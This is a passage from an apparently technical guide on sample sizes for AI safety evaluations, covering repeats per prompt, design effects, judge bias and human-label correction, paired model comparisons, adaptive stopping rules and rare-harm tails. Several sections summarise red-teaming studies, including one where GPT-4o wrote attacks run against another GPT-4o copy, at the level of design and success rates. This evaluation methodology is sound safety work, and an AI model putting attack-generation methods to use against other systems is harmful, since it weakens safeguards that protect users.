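Most of the sample sizes given so far assume independent scores. In practice, an evaluator often sends each prompt several times, writes many prompts from one template and uses a single judge to score everything. Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, so a repeat usually adds less information than a response to a new prompt. The judge's errors can affect the whole run. Depending on how the evaluator splits the budget, 5,000 responses can be as informative as 5,000 independent ones or as only a few hundred.

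### The value of a repeat

Suppose a run sends $N$ prompts and collects $m$ responses to each, so $n = Nm$. Every prompt has a long-run average score, which the evaluator would find by sending it an unlimited number of times. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of these averages between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ the typical variance of the responses within one prompt. If the prompts are a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about, the variance of the run's mean is

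$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}.$$

Repeats shrink only the second term. The best number of repeats depends on prices. If each prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and each response costs $c_r$ to generate and judge, a budget $C$ pays for $N = C/(c_p + m c_r)$ prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2 c_p + \sigma_w^2 c_r + \sigma_b^2 c_r\, m + \frac{\sigma_w^2 c_p}{m}\right).$$

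Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Suppose a fifth of the example score's variance lies between prompts, so $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2 = 4$. If a prompt costs $1 and a response costs $0.04, the best number of repeats per prompt is $\sqrt{25 \times 4} = 10$. The table shows the cost of estimating the mean to within 20%.

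| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total responses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,126 | 5,126 | $5,331 |
| 3 | 2,393 | 7,179 | $2,680 |
| 5 | 1,846 | 9,230 | $2,215 |
| 10 | 1,436 | 14,360 | $2,010 |
| 20 | 1,231 | 24,620 | $2,216 |
| 50 | 1,108 | 55,400 | $3,324 |

The cheapest plan uses almost three times as many responses as the plan with no repeats but costs 62% less. Using half or double the best number of repeats adds only about 10% to the cost. This margin requires at least 1,026 prompts, however many repeats are used, because with fewer the variance between prompts alone would be too large.

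If prompts are free, the formula gives one response per prompt, the smallest possible $m$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a fixed number of responses and an unlimited supply of independent prompts.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both variances for code-writing. The study ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two prompt wordings, and marked each program pass or fail. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. With a within-to-between ratio of about 0.28, the best number of repeats at the example's prices would be two or three instead of ten. These results come from one benchmark at a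 low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), and a higher temperature would probably increase the variance within prompts.

If the goal is to estimate the average score on the exact prompts in the run, the between-prompt term disappears and repeats are the only way to gain precision. When a run samples $N$ prompts from a benchmark of $N_0$, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the between-prompt term is multiplied by $1 - N/N_0$. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 runs of a model on 99 problems as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99. A safety evaluator usually cares about new prompts, because real users and attackers will write their own.

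### The design effect

Statisticians describe the loss from clustering with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

It is also the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. With $m$ samples per cluster, the variance of the mean is the variance for independent samples multiplied by the design effect,

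$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

In the example, $\rho = 0.2$ and ten responses per prompt give a design effect of 2.8. The 14,360 responses therefore give the same precision as about 5,130 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the clustering would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2.8}$, or 1.67.

A cluster is any group of related responses, such as responses to prompts from one template, to variations on one jailbreak or within one conversation. If clusters differ in size, using the average size is a reasonable approximation. The simplest correct analysis averages the scores within each cluster and treats these averages as the data. The sample size in the earlier formulas is then the number of clusters, and the variance and skewness are those of the cluster averages.

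With few clusters, the variance between them is hard to estimate, so a t interval is safer. For ten clusters, its multiplier is 2.26. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested the t correction on simulated pass/fail data from 20 people with about 30 texts each and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Adjusting a standard interval for the design effect alone gave 93.0% coverage, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%. A bootstrap that resampled whole people, with an extra imaginary person to stabilise it, reached only 91.7%.

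### Predicting the loss before a run

An evaluator needs $\rho$ to plan the run, but can't measure it before collecting data. Qiu tested whether earlier results could provide an estimate, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many versions of each grade-school maths problem, made by changing details in a template. One small maths model attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, with the same mix of difficulty but different numbers of templates, and measured how much the average score varied between sets.

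| Templates × problems from each | SD of the score, in points | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

Concentrating the same 100 problems on ten templates made the SD about 3.5 times as large. About three-quarters of the variance in success rates lay between templates, so adding another problem from the same template did little to reduce the SD. With 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would lower the SD by only about 2%.

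Qiu estimated $\rho$ from a pilot on 15 of the original questions and used it to predict how many times larger the SD would be with ten templates than with 100, for problems based on the other 85 questions. The pilot's $\rho$ of 0.74 gave a predicted ratio of 2.77, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template sets used a large share of those available (30 out of 40 at one difficulty level). Such sets overlap heavily, so their scores vary less than the formula predicts. Correcting for this raised the predicted ratio to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 choices of pilot questions, and individual predictions were off by −13% to +16%.

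Qiu's other test used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories and public results for 129 AI systems. Results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted the typical inflation for the other 119 to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. Tasks in the same repository were only weakly related, with a median $\rho$ of about 0.035, but drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the SD from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The prediction is for a typical system, and $\rho$ ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across systems.

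After the run, widening ordinary intervals by the square root of the pilot's design effect raised their coverage on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic sets to between 93% and 98%. Bootstrapping the run's own templates gave only 85% coverage with ten templates, because so few templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ. On SWE-bench, bootstrapping a single repository gave 0% coverage.

A pilot can take more model calls than the evaluation itself, however. The one for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 calls, while a full evaluation took 1,600, so a pilot makes sense only if the evaluator can reuse the estimate. Qiu also warns that a good prediction doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra variance. On another set of maths problems, the formula fitted well because the mix of subjects and difficulty changed between draws, and fixing the mix removed the extra variance. An evaluator of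 harm can likewise fix the share of prompts from each harm category.

Both of Qiu's main benchmarks are pass/fail tests of capability, and this leaves two gaps for safety scores:

- **Severity.** Estimates of $\rho$ for a skewed score can depend on one or two responses. Take a pilot with 100 prompts, five responses to each, a variance of 0.226 and an estimated $\rho$ of 0.2. If one more extreme response scores 20, the usual estimate of $\rho$ falls to about 0.04, and the best number of repeats in the earlier example rises from 10 to 23. If a second response to the same prompt also scores 20, $\rho$ goes back up to about 0.24.
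- **Repeated attempts.** Qiu also predicted the inflation for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A red team that reports whether an attack works within 16 tries has the same kind of score.

### What two safety runs can estimate

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks, ran each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o, and used a third copy to judge whether each attempt succeeded. They set the number of attacks with the worst-case proportion formula, using a margin of error of five percentage points. They chose 50 repeats mainly to limit computing costs, and reported that further repeats barely changed the estimated success rates.

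This design shows which attacks work reliably, with a margin of error of at most about 14 points on each attack's success rate. Most attacks in the run had success rates near zero, but a smaller group had much higher rates. One attempt per attack could not have separated an attack that always works from one that succeeded by chance. A method that improved the attack-writing prompt by comparing similar attacks with different success rates also beat a version that used single attempts.

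The design is inefficient for estimating the average success rate. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 50 repeats would narrow the worst-case margin from 5.0 points to 3.6. Trying 19,200 different attacks once each would narrow it to 0.7 points, with about 50% more model calls. An attack that works 2% of the time still has a 36% chance of failing all 50 attempts. The run also recorded only success or failure, not severity.

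*The Instability of Safety* used more prompts and fewer repeats. Four small models each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. When the majority was taken from the five responses at a single temperature, agreement ranged from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the response being tested also counted towards the majority.

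The 92.5% figure measures how well one response classifies a prompt, not how well a run estimates average harm. Suppose every prompt in a run produces a harmful response 30% of the time. One response per prompt gives the right average, 30%, even though that response is often unrepresentative of its prompt. A majority vote over three responses would label about 22% of prompts harmful, and over 20 responses about 2%. An evaluator who wants the mean should therefore average all the responses rather than take a majority vote. In the study, requests for copyrighted text got by far the least stable answers. The judge's labels do not measure how harmful any of the answers were.

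### Errors that more responses cannot fix

A judge's random noise, such as giving the same response different scores on different days, averages out over many responses, but its bias does not. If a judge scores every response 0.02 too high, the mean will be 0.02 too high whether the run has 500 responses or 500,000, and a larger run only narrows the interval around that biased mean.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the same 35,005 responses and agreed on 89% of them. But Llama labelled 5.6% as full compliance, the worst outcome, while Haiku labelled 8.3%, about 1.5 times as many. Collecting more responses from the tested models would not show which judge was more accurate.

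Some methods give extra judge calls or repeats to the items whose scores vary most, including those in Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, and in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025). This reduces random noise but does not correct a judge's bias.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much judges contribute to the uncertainty of a safety score, using 141 prompt-response pairs from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Three judges scored each pair with five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repeats. Differences between the judges' average scores made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall mean, and their disagreements about particular items another 16.7%. Repeating the same judge call contributed less than 0.5%. Moving from one judge and one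 wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% with nine times as many judge calls. The full design would cut it by only another 5% or so, with 120 times as many calls as the single-judge setup.

The exact percentages are uncertain because three judges provide little evidence about how much judges differ. They also assume that a different judge could have been used. An evaluator committed to a fixed panel can use a narrower interval, but it describes the panel's average verdict, not the true harm. Messing ran a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording covered the full panel's average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share, and Messing notes that checking whether judges are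 correct takes outside evidence such as human labels.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap judge scores with a small number of human ones. The judge scores all $n$ responses, and people score a random subset of $n_h$ responses without seeing the judge's scores. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar J + \overline{(H-J)},$$

where $\bar J$ is the judge's average over all the responses and the last term is the average difference between the human score $H$ and the judge score $J$ in the subset. If the judge's overall average is 0.12 and it scores the subset 0.03 higher than people do, the corrected estimate is 0.09. The interval includes the uncertainty in that correction. A refined version gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well its scores track the human ones.

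The gain depends on $r^2$, the squared correlation between judge and human scores. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_h}{1 - r^2\,(1 - n_h/n)}$$

human-scored responses. With 100 human labels, 5,000 judged responses and $r^2 = 0.6$, this is 243. The judge has more than doubled the value of the labels, but the run is nowhere near as precise as 5,000 human scores. For a 20% margin on the example score with 20,000 judged responses, an evaluator would need about 2,420 human labels at $r^2 = 0.6$ and about 670 at $r^2 = 0.9$.

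In Arawjo's simulations for evalstats, the method becomes worthwhile when $r^2$ is about 0.4, where it makes each human label worth about one and a half. At 0.2 there is almost no gain, so Arawjo advises dropping the judge or improving it. The software requires at least 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends 30 per model or condition. The labeled responses must be a random sample, and the same labels must not be used to tune the judge.

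Judge scores need the correction even when judges agree well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rubric ratings, statistical tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually regard as almost perfect. With real data, six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average agreed substantially with human raters, but an ordinary test on the judge scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the full set of human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test also found no significant difference, and it gave a false alarm in 5% of 300 repeats with different random samples of labels.

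These simulations focused on bounded scores, and rare harms are harder to correct for. If a judge gave a score of zero to the worst 1% of responses, which contribute more than half of the example score's mean, 100 random human labels would have a 37% chance of including none of them. The correction would then miss the judge's error, and the interval would be too narrow. An evaluator could label more of the responses that the judge scores highly and reweight them, but this would not catch harmful responses that the judge scores as harmless.

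### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If the question is which of two models is more harmful, the evaluator should send both the same prompts and analyse the difference in score for each prompt. Some prompts elicit more harm from any model, and subtracting removes this shared variation. Suppose both models have the same variances and the correlation between their average scores on a prompt is $c$. The variance of the difference between their means is then

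$$\frac{2}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2(1-c) + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right),$$

whereas separate sets of $N$ prompts would give the same expression without the factor $1-c$.

With the variances from the earlier example and $c = 0.8$, pairing lowers the variance by 16% if each model answers each prompt once, and by 57% if it answers ten times. Pairing helps more with repeats because it can't remove the random variation between responses to the same prompt. At the earlier prices, it also raises the best number of responses per prompt from ten to about 16 for each model, because each prompt is used for two models and less of the variance lies between prompts.

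Pairing also helps with skewed scores. If the two models are similarly harmful, extreme differences are about equally likely in both directions, so the skewness mostly cancels, although the extreme values remain. Even with pairing, a small benchmark isn't precise enough for every comparison. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models by pass rate and compared each with the next on the same 99 problems, and 12 of the 15 differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

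Pairing also does not cancel a judge's bias if the bias affects the two models differently. Arawjo simulated a judge that favours long answers and used it to compare two versions of a writing assistant on 60 transcripts. The version with shorter answers was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. With human labels for 15 transcripts, prediction-powered inference estimated that it was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction reversed the judge's result in only about 63% of repeated draws, so 15 labels were barely enough even for this fairly large effect. In a paired design, people must label both models' responses to the same prompts.

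## Can a run stop once its interval is narrow enough?

Every plan so far fixes the number of responses before the run begins, so the evaluator has to guess the variance. An evaluator can instead recompute the interval as scores arrive and stop when it is narrow enough, which makes the run longer for models whose scores vary more. The theory behind this is old, and several software tools that apply it to language models appeared in 2026. But the method can fail badly on harm scores, because the interval is very narrow until the first harmful response appears, and the run may stop before then.

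### Stopping on width

After a minimum number of responses, the evaluator computes the running SD $s_n$ and stops at the first $n$ for which

$$n \ge \frac{z^2 s_n^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is the margin-of-error formula with the running variance in place of the true one.

Stopping a run once its interval is narrow enough is safer than stopping when the average looks striking, because the width depends on the spread of the scores and not on their average. For normal scores, the average and the SD are independent, so stopping when the SD is small does not push the average up or down. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) draws the same contrast with traditional sequential tests, where the estimated effect decides when to stop. If an evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten equally spaced points in a run, at least one of the ten misses the true mean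 in about 19% of runs. Someone who stops when the average looks striking will often stop at a point where the interval misses.

For other distributions, Chow and Robbins (1965) showed that as the target width shrinks to zero, the coverage at the stopping point approaches the nominal level, and the number of samples approaches the number a fixed plan would use if the variance were known. This happens because a narrow target requires a long run, during which $s_n^2$ settles close to $\sigma^2$. The result needs only a finite variance, but it doesn't guarantee the coverage at any particular width.

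For the example score, a run can reliably stop this way only if the target width is very small. The running variance takes about 112,000 responses to reach a relative standard error of 10%, and by then the margin is about 4% of the mean. With a 20% margin, the stopping point varies widely and depends on the average, because the average and SD of skewed scores move together. About a fifth of runs reach 3,200 responses without a score above 10. Their variance is then typically near 0.226, so they stop at around 3,200 responses instead of 5,126. Their averages are about 9% too low, and by a normal approximation about one in seven of their intervals lies entirely below the true mean, compared with a nominal one in 40.

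*Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests* reports a similar effect under a different stopping rule. In 10,000 simulated runs per setting, adding a skewed component to normal data worsened the coverage of intervals based on the normal curve. Bootstrap intervals had substantially better coverage.

### Intervals that allow constant checking

An ordinary interval makes a promise about one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, makes a promise about all of them at once:

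$$\Pr(\mu \in CI_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With a confidence sequence, the evaluator can check the interval after every response and stop for any reason, and the interval will still have its stated coverage. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that with ordinary intervals, the chance of an error keeps growing as the checks continue.

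The price is a wider interval. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version for failure rates, built on Hoeffding's inequality, whose half-width after $n$ responses is

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence, $r_n$ falls to 0.05 after 1,222 responses, compared with 738 for a single look. The formula doesn't quite guarantee 95% confidence, because its allowance for error shrinks like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on with each doubling of $n$, and that series has no finite sum. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate in a run that never stopped would eventually leave the band. The excess error should be small in runs of ordinary length, but an evaluator who wants a strict guarantee can plan ten looks and allow each an error of 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 1,199 samples for the same 0.05.

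Since $r_n$ depends only on $n$, every run that stops on width would stop at 1,222 responses, so this rule saves no samples. A run can end earlier if it stops once the whole interval lies above or below the permitted failure rate. Suppose that rate is 5%. If 20% of responses fail, the whole interval lies above the limit after about 129 responses. If none fail, showing that the rate is below the limit takes all 1,222.

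The width of a betting interval depends on the scores. If each stake depends only on earlier scores and the true mean is the one being tested, the gambler's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks. These intervals need a known maximum score. For scores without one, the Catoni-style sequences extend Catoni's estimator to constant checking and allow tails so heavy that the skewness is infinite. The evaluator must still assume a bound on the spread of the scores, either on the variance or on a lower moment.

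### How optstop decides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released the most developed tool, a Python package called optstop that works with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. It checks precision at two levels, each with its own target width. For each prompt, it checks whether more repeats are worthwhile. For each grouping, usually one model on one task, it checks whether to skip all remaining trials.

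The main rule stops the run when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a threshold, such as 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale (±2.5 points). At the grouping level, the interval comes from a hierarchical model that pools information across prompts, as in HiBayES. A fallback rule, called stabilisation, fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the run when the slope is nearly zero. Interval widths shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so they always flatten eventually, sometimes long before they reach the target. AISI's *Optimal stopping* therefore goes too far in presenting a stable width as a sign that more data would add nothing. Because a run can end without reaching the target, a report should state which rule ended it. The fallback seems to matter little in practice. According to *Knowing When to Stop*, it would not have ended any run in the main experiment under the default settings.

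When estimated performance falls below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so a target of 0.05 is effectively 0.01. The rule is stricter here because a single rare success at a dangerous task may be the most important result. In one simulation with a nominal success rate of 1% and a realised rate of 0.65%, the run without this adjustment stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%. With the adjustment, it stopped after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%.

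This protection may be weaker in ordinary use, because the simulation applied the adjustment to any estimate below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. At the default, an estimate of 2.7% after 120 trials might not have triggered it. The adjustment also covers only low scores, so it suits a harm score, where zero means harmless, but not a benchmark that reports the share of safe responses, where rare failures put the score just below 100%.

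### Savings of 57% to 97%

*Knowing When to Stop* tested the package in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middle and high performance. Each full run had 200 prompts (198 in one setting) and ten responses per prompt. The software let every run finish, recorded where it would have stopped, and compared the average up to that point with the full average. The pass/fail settings used maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The others used WritingBench, a test of writing quality, and varied the length limit on answers to change the scores.

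| Score type | Share of trials saved | Average saving | Average change in score (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 59–84% | 73% | 0.006 |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% | 0.011 |

The continuous runs stopped after only 54 to 142 responses out of 2,000, and no setting's score changed by more than 0.022.

The percentages depend heavily on the size of the full run. With 100 prompts and five responses each, the same threshold saved 46% and 52% on two pass/fail tasks and 80% on a continuous one. The conference abstract of *Knowing When to Stop* calls the larger design representative, while the full paper calls it illustrative, which is fairer. In the paper's comparison, fixed samples of the same size as the shortened runs, drawn in random order, gave averages within 0.017 of the full result for pass/fail scores and 0.003 for continuous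 ones. A smaller fixed run would have done about as well, which suggests that optstop achieved its savings by finding the right size without knowing the variance.

None of the nine settings measured a rare harm, and the continuous model would suit rare harms poorly. It assumes that each prompt's average score is approximately normal, by the central limit theorem, but with the example score and ten responses per prompt, 60% of prompts would average exactly zero. The default interval width is also too coarse. For a language model with a mean toxicity of 0.003, like Qwen in Zhou's pilot, even the stricter target width of 0.01 allows a margin of ±0.005, which is larger than the mean. The statistical model also keeps each prompt's rate above about 0.25%, so its interval can never contain a true rate of one in 1,000.

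Ratings carry a different risk, because optstop stops once it has identified the *most common* rating with enough confidence. If 95% of responses get a 0, that happens early, while the frequency and severity of the other ratings are still uncertain. *Knowing When to Stop* warns against confusing the two quantities. The paper reports 15 replays of each of the three rating runs, with the prompts shuffled. The intervals contained the full run's mean rating in 0, 12 and 1 of the 15 replays. An evaluator who wants the mean rating should use the continuous setting and choose the interval width for that purpose.

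### An interval for the sampled prompts only

In a simulation with synthetic pass/fail data, optstop's nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. *Knowing When to Stop* attributes this to small samples, which make intervals hard to calibrate, and to the model's indirect estimate of the population mean. The prompts account for nearly all of the gap.

The interval is for the average success rate over the prompts in the run. It includes the random variation between responses, $\sigma_w^2/(Nm)$, but not the uncertainty from sampling these prompts rather than others, $\sigma_b^2/N$. The simulated prompts had $\sigma_b^2 = \sigma_w^2/10$ and ten responses each, so the two terms were equal. The reported 94% interval was therefore too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and contains the true rate only 82% of the time.

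More repeats per prompt make this worse. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts can apply the width rule to the prompt averages instead.

### Other tools from 2026

*SafeLLM4SE* applies the width rule to an ordinary 95% interval, with a minimum number of runs and a token budget. It uses a t, bootstrap or Wilson interval depending on the data, and does not adjust for repeated checks. In its case study, each observation was a model's success rate over one complete pass through HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With a minimum of 30 passes and a target width of 0.01, the run stopped at 30 passes for a Gemini model and 67 for Qwen-Coder. The fixed formula with the observed SDs gives 19 and 64. The rule therefore stopped at nearly the right size for Qwen-Coder without relying on the minimum, but the data were easy because averages over 164 problems are close to normal.

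*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated checks with Stuart Pocock's method from clinical trials. The evaluator checks the results after each batch and replaces 1.96 with a larger constant, the same at every check. For ten checks the constant is about 2.56, so reaching a given width takes about 70% more samples than with a single check. The evaluator may stop at any planned check for any reason. The method assumes independent scores, approximately normal averages and a number of checks fixed in advance.

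Arviv and colleagues tested early stopping on stored results for 206 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from the Open VLM Leaderboard. Stopping at a margin of ±2.5 points saved 80% of the samples. Stopping when extra samples brought little improvement saved 44% and lost 0.13 points of precision. The interval narrowed more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ predicts. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 reduced its width from 2.9 points to 2.7, rather than to the predicted 2.2 or so. Arviv and colleagues trace this to small, variable datasets that count as much as the large ones in the overall average. The interval for a harm evaluation with a few prompts in its most dangerous category could level off for the same reason, and adding prompts to that category would be the remedy.

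Researchers have also used confidence sequences to choose which question to ask next, based on how earlier models answered each one. In synthetic tests, picking questions at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. The interval narrows more slowly when predictions from the earlier models are bad or when the run concentrates on a few questions.

### When the first scores are all zero

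The example score is zero in 95% of responses, so the first 30 responses are all zero with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. When that happens, the normal interval and the bootstrap interval that *SafeLLM4SE* recommends for skewed data both have zero width, so a rule with a minimum of 30 responses stops the run immediately. The evaluator then reports a mean of 0 for a model whose true mean is 0.0824.

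The error can still occur after one harmful response. If the only non-zero score so far is $x$, the standard error is exactly $x/n$, and with a target half-width of 0.0165 the run stops when $n$ reaches about $119x$. A single score of 0.5 followed by zeros would end the run at response 60. Whatever the value of $x$, the reported mean is about 0.0084, a tenth of the true value, and the interval's upper end is 0.025.

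The same problem arises in a real red-teaming study. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) had AI therapists talk to simulated patients with alcohol use disorder over up to four weekly sessions. The six conditions included ChatGPT, Gemini, a Character.AI persona, a deliberately harmful chatbot and a self-help booklet. Each condition had 30 patient pairings, with more pairings for the more common types of patient. The outcomes included counts of crises, dropouts and suicides.

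To check whether 30 pairings were enough, the team calculated the minimum sample that each metric required. The average was 9.68 and the maximum 22.9, both below 30. But for count metrics that were always zero, the check gave a required sample of 1, because it treats an outcome that never varies as perfectly measured. If an event happens in none of 30 independent pairings, its true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Zero events in 30 pairings is therefore poor reassurance about suicide, or any other outcome where one event in 20 would be a disaster. The always-zero metrics also lower the reported average, so 9.68 makes the design look more adequate than it is.

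### Safeguards against stopping too soon

**A minimum number of responses** is the simplest safeguard. With the example score, a minimum of 100 reduces the chance of an all-zero start to 0.6%. About 4% of runs would still meet the width target at that point because their few non-zero scores were small. The right minimum depends on how rare the harm is, which the evaluator doesn't know. If only 0.5% of responses scored above zero, 61% of runs would start with 100 zeros.

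**Requiring a minimum number of non-zero scores** before stopping makes runs longer when such scores are rarer. Setting the target interval width as a share of the running mean, such as ±20%, instead of a fixed number has the same effect, and an all-zero run never meets such a target. If 5% of responses are non-zero, the run needs at least about 91 non-zero scores to reach ±20%, even if those scores are all identical. A run on a harmless model never stops under either rule, so the plan also needs a budget and a statement of the upper limit to report if the budget runs out.

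A prior or correction that rules out zero variance keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when all the scores so far are identical. Chow and Robbins added $1/n$ to the sample variance. With a target half-width of 0.0165, an all-zero run then continues until response 119, and only 0.2% of runs on the example score get that far without a non-zero score. The effect of the correction depends on the units of the score, since the same $1/n$ is negligible for damage in dollars.

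A Bayesian prior also keeps a run from stopping after a few early zeros, and it is set in the units of the score. With the gamma prior used in the normal-model calculations, which has shape 2 and is centred on an SD of 0.602, the 95% credible interval after $n$ zeros has a half-width of roughly $4 \times 0.602/n$. A run that has produced only zeros therefore continues until about response 143, and only 0.07% of runs are still all zeros by then. The prior matters less as the data accumulate, so it does not prevent a run that has missed the extreme scores from stopping at 3,200 responses.

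A known maximum score gives the strongest protection against stopping too early, because the interval can then allow for harmful responses that have not appeared. If the example score had a cap of 10, a guaranteed upper limit for the mean after 30 zeros would be 0.95, which is too high to suggest a precise result. Bounds like this need several times as many responses as the normal formula even when the sample size is fixed in advance, and more if they must allow constant checking.

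For a severely skewed score, a minimum sample size based on skewness may make adaptive stopping pointless. Cochran's rule sets that minimum at about 10,200 responses for the example score, while a run using the width rule with a 20% margin would stop at around half that. Adaptive stopping removes the need to guess the variance, but the evaluator still has to guess the shape of the tail to set the minimum, which is harder.

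An evaluator can test any combination of these safeguards by simulation before the run. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) recommends judging such rules by both their coverage and their average stopping time. When a rule fixes the interval's width, excess caution makes the run longer, so 99% coverage may mean only that the rule wastes samples.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

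Bayesian statisticians have a principled reply to worries about repeated checks. A stopping rule looks at the scores and decides whether to continue. Once the scores are known, that decision does not depend on the unknown parameters $\theta$, so it contributes a factor that cancels from Bayes' theorem:

$$f(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_n, \text{ stopped at } n) \propto f(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n f(x_i\mid\theta).$$

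The posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned $n$ responses or stopped at $n$ after looking at every score. *Knowing When to Stop* relies on this argument, known as the Stopping Rule Principle, but only for the grouping level. According to the paper, the argument does not strictly cover optstop's prompt-level calculations, where the prior depends on the data.

For a frequentist, coverage still depends on the stopping rule, because coverage is defined over repeated runs on one model. Both sides are right, as an example shows. Suppose an evaluator tests two kinds of models: harmless ones, which always score zero, and harmful ones, which have scores distributed like the example score. The evaluator stops after 30 responses if all are zero.

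If half of all models are harmful, the posterior probability that a model with 30 zeros is harmful is 0.215/1.215, or about 18%. A correct 95% credible set therefore includes the harmful mean, 0.0824, so the zero-width interval came from a bad statistical model, not from the stopping rule. If only 1% of models are harmful, the probability of harm after 30 zeros is about 0.2%, and a 95% credible set contains only a mean of zero. This set is wrong about 0.2% of the time averaged over all models, as a Bayesian would expect, but 21% of the time for harmful models.

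A safety evaluation is mainly meant to catch the 1% of models that are harmful, so a low error rate averaged over mostly harmless models is not very reassuring. Requiring 59 zeros before stopping brings the error rate for harmful models below 5%. The evaluator can work out that number before the run without settling the philosophical dispute.

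## How many samples does it take to measure the tail instead of the mean?

Two models can have the same average score even if one has much worse responses in the tail, which are the ones that matter most. The example score has a mean of 0.0824, the same as if every response had that trivial score, but its worst 1% of responses average 4.64. Rare responses can also be frequent in absolute terms once a model is in use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could occur thousands of times daily.

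An evaluator can describe the tail by a high quantile, CVaR, or the chance that a score exceeds a severity threshold. Only a small share of responses helps estimate these quantities, so the sample size depends mainly on how many extreme scores the run contains.

### Ruling out a failure rate

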